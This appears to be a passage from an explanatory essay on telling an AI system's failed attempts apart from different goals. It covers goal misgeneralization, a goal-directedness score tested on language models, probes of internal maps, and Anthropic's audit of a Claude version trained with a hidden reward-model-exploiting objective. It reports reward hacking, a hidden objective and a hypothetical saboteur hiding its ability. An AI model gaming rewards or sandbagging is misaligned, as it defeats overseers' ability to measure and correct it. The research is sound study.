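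They also report a case where it is unclear what the system's trainers rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to give informative answers even when they were harmful. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred this answer. If so, the model was doing what they had rewarded, and this wasn't goal misgeneralization.

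### Allowing for ability

A second substitute for "trying" is to measure what a system can do and then ask whether it does it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result given its ability} - \text{random result}}$$

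where each result is an average. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its ability, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse.

For example, suppose two models have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Both build towers of 16 cm. The first measures blocks well enough to have reached 17 cm, so it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. The second measures badly and could only have reached 16 cm, so it scores 1 for a tower of the same height.

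Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks in March and April 2025. The tasks took place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%.

- *Information gathering:* build the tallest two-block tower.
- *Cognitive effort:* given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible.
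- *Plan and execute:* also build those towers, with a 20% chance that each action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined:* do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate ability, they tested each part of a task separately. For the first task, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts, each time adding similar errors to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was the best result they expected from that model.

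Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, though no block could be that tall. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a suboptimal tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores.

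The score also differed from success on the task. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they carried out their plans about as well as they performed in the separate test. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building towers on request but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower.

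Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the separate parts of the task in a single conversation to check whether the models simply got worse as the conversation grew longer. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length wasn't the full explanation. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though they stayed well below what its ability allowed.

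We can count knowledge as part of ability, which helps with the apples example. Suppose oranges are worth 1, apples 0 and a random choice 0.5. Someone first asks each assistant which fruit the employer prefers, and takes his answer as a measure of what he knows.

| Assistant | Answer | Expected result | Actual result | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest but mistaken | Apples | 0 | 0 | 1 |
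| Spiteful, answers truthfully | Oranges | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Spiteful, lies | Apples | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score distinguishes the honest assistant from the saboteur without reference to what either is trying to do, but only if the saboteur doesn't hide its ability on the small tasks. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, so that a model shows its full ability on them. This assumption is much more plausible for a model measuring blocks than for one that has a reason to hold back.

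A low score also doesn't show what else the system is using its ability for. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops early may be serving that other goal, or it may not see that more measurements would help. In the logs, they found that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to do the tasks, which counts against a failure to see this. As with MEG, the thermostat with a dead heater also gets no credit under this score. Its best possible result is the same as the random one, so the score is 0/0.

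### Looking for the goal inside

A third substitute is a mechanism inside the system that directs its behaviour towards a particular outcome. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one form it might take. A chess program searches through possible moves and chooses the one that leads to the position with the highest score. A trained program might have similarly learned to search through options and rank them by an objective represented inside it. This *inner objective* could differ from the one training rewarded. If researchers could read it, they could tell a failed search for coins from a successful search for the end of the level.

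Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without an inner objective. The CoinRun program might contain only a set of learned responses that together move it to the right.

Reading an objective from part of a system can also be misleading. The CoinRun program was trained together with a *critic*, a component that estimates how many points will follow from each situation. These estimates seem to show what the program was trained to pursue. Langosco and colleagues compared them for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the program went straight through. The part of the network that chose the moves was therefore not following the critic's estimates.

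In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness itself, using a measure that depends on optimality, generality and the *sparsity* of the reward function. A sparse reward function gives points in few situations. CoinRun, for example, rewards only getting the coin. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to predict from a model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while handling an input) whether it was trained with sparse or dense rewards, and took sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness.

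Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal counts against this method too, because a classifier that works on some systems may fail on others. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. The method also has a simpler problem in telling failed attempts from different goals. The CoinRun program that ignored the coin and the one that learned to fetch it both trained on the same sparse reward, so a classifier that detected sparsity perfectly would give the same answer for both.

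Researchers can also look for what a system believes, which would help them recognise a failure caused by a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids with walls. They trained a *probe*, a small network that reads information from activations, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it was less reliable about walls.

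Arghal and colleagues then looked at the moves that were wrong on the real grid and found that, on average, 57.9% of them were right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many failures came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Such evidence would clear the honest assistant, but the figure should be compared with chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves are often right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the probe may have missed some of the model's information about the grid.

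Another of their experiments suggests a competing goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might have thought the key was useful, or been drawn to keys regardless. A map of the grid can't show which, since the key was really there.

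In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective, which the people running the test already knew. Samuel Marks and colleagues first gave a version of Claude invented documents describing quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. This supports attributing to it the goal of pleasing the reward model, because that goal predicted the new behaviour and a list of trained habits would not have.

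Someone who saw just one of the model's recipes might have thought it was a bad cook, but if she knew its objective, she could see that the chocolate served another goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the objective, while the fourth could only send the model messages and failed. But the successful teams could also search the documents that had taught the model about the quirks, so their success doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. They also knew there was something to find.

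### Whether such a mechanism would be an intention

There are two answers to whether finding such a mechanism avoids attributing an intention. The first is that it does, because one can describe the mechanism entirely by its effects. For example, a thermostat's dial changes the target without affecting the device's ability to control temperature, and one can describe this without attributing desires to the dial. An attempt fails when the mechanism is set to the right target but something else goes wrong, whereas the system has a different goal when the mechanism is set to another target.

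On the second answer, a sufficiently sophisticated mechanism is an intention, even if the engineer who finds it calls it an "inner objective". Many philosophers would say that an intention is just a state inside a system that represents an outcome, combines with information about the world and causes whichever action would bring the outcome about. Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system for its goals fits the philosophical tradition that explains actions by beliefs, desires and intentions better than it fits Dennett's view, because that tradition takes an internal state to be the cause of the action.

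The first answer seems right for the thermostat and the second is at least plausible for Hubinger's searching program, so the answer depends largely on which mechanism researchers find. An experiment could help. If researchers identify the part of the CoinRun program that seems to make it go right, they could alter that part so that it should send the program to a gem instead, and then check three things.

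1. *The new target.* The program should go to the gem from many starting points, including in levels where the gem is on the left.
2. *Its ability.* It should avoid enemies and lava as well as before. If it starts falling into the lava, they may have damaged the program without redirecting it.
3. *The role of the altered part.* Changing a belief can also redirect a system. If someone could alter the assistant's memory so that he thought his employer liked oranges, he would buy oranges with the same skill. To tell a belief from an aim, the researchers should give the system new information in the ordinary way. A part that records where the gem is should change when the gem moves, while a part that makes the program seek gems should not.

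If the program passed all three checks, there would be a real difference inside it between failing at a goal and having a different one. If no such change worked, its behaviour might have a direction without any separate part that sets it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research which found that mice represent their progress through a task and need not represent its goal. Neither result would show whether "intention" is the right word, since people who disagree about that could expect the same results.

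Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at something similar. They replaced some of GPT-OSS-20B's activations with activations from a grid in which the goal or the model's own position differed. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions where their probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it chooses a move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so it gives little evidence about whether the model has a separate mechanism that sets its goal.
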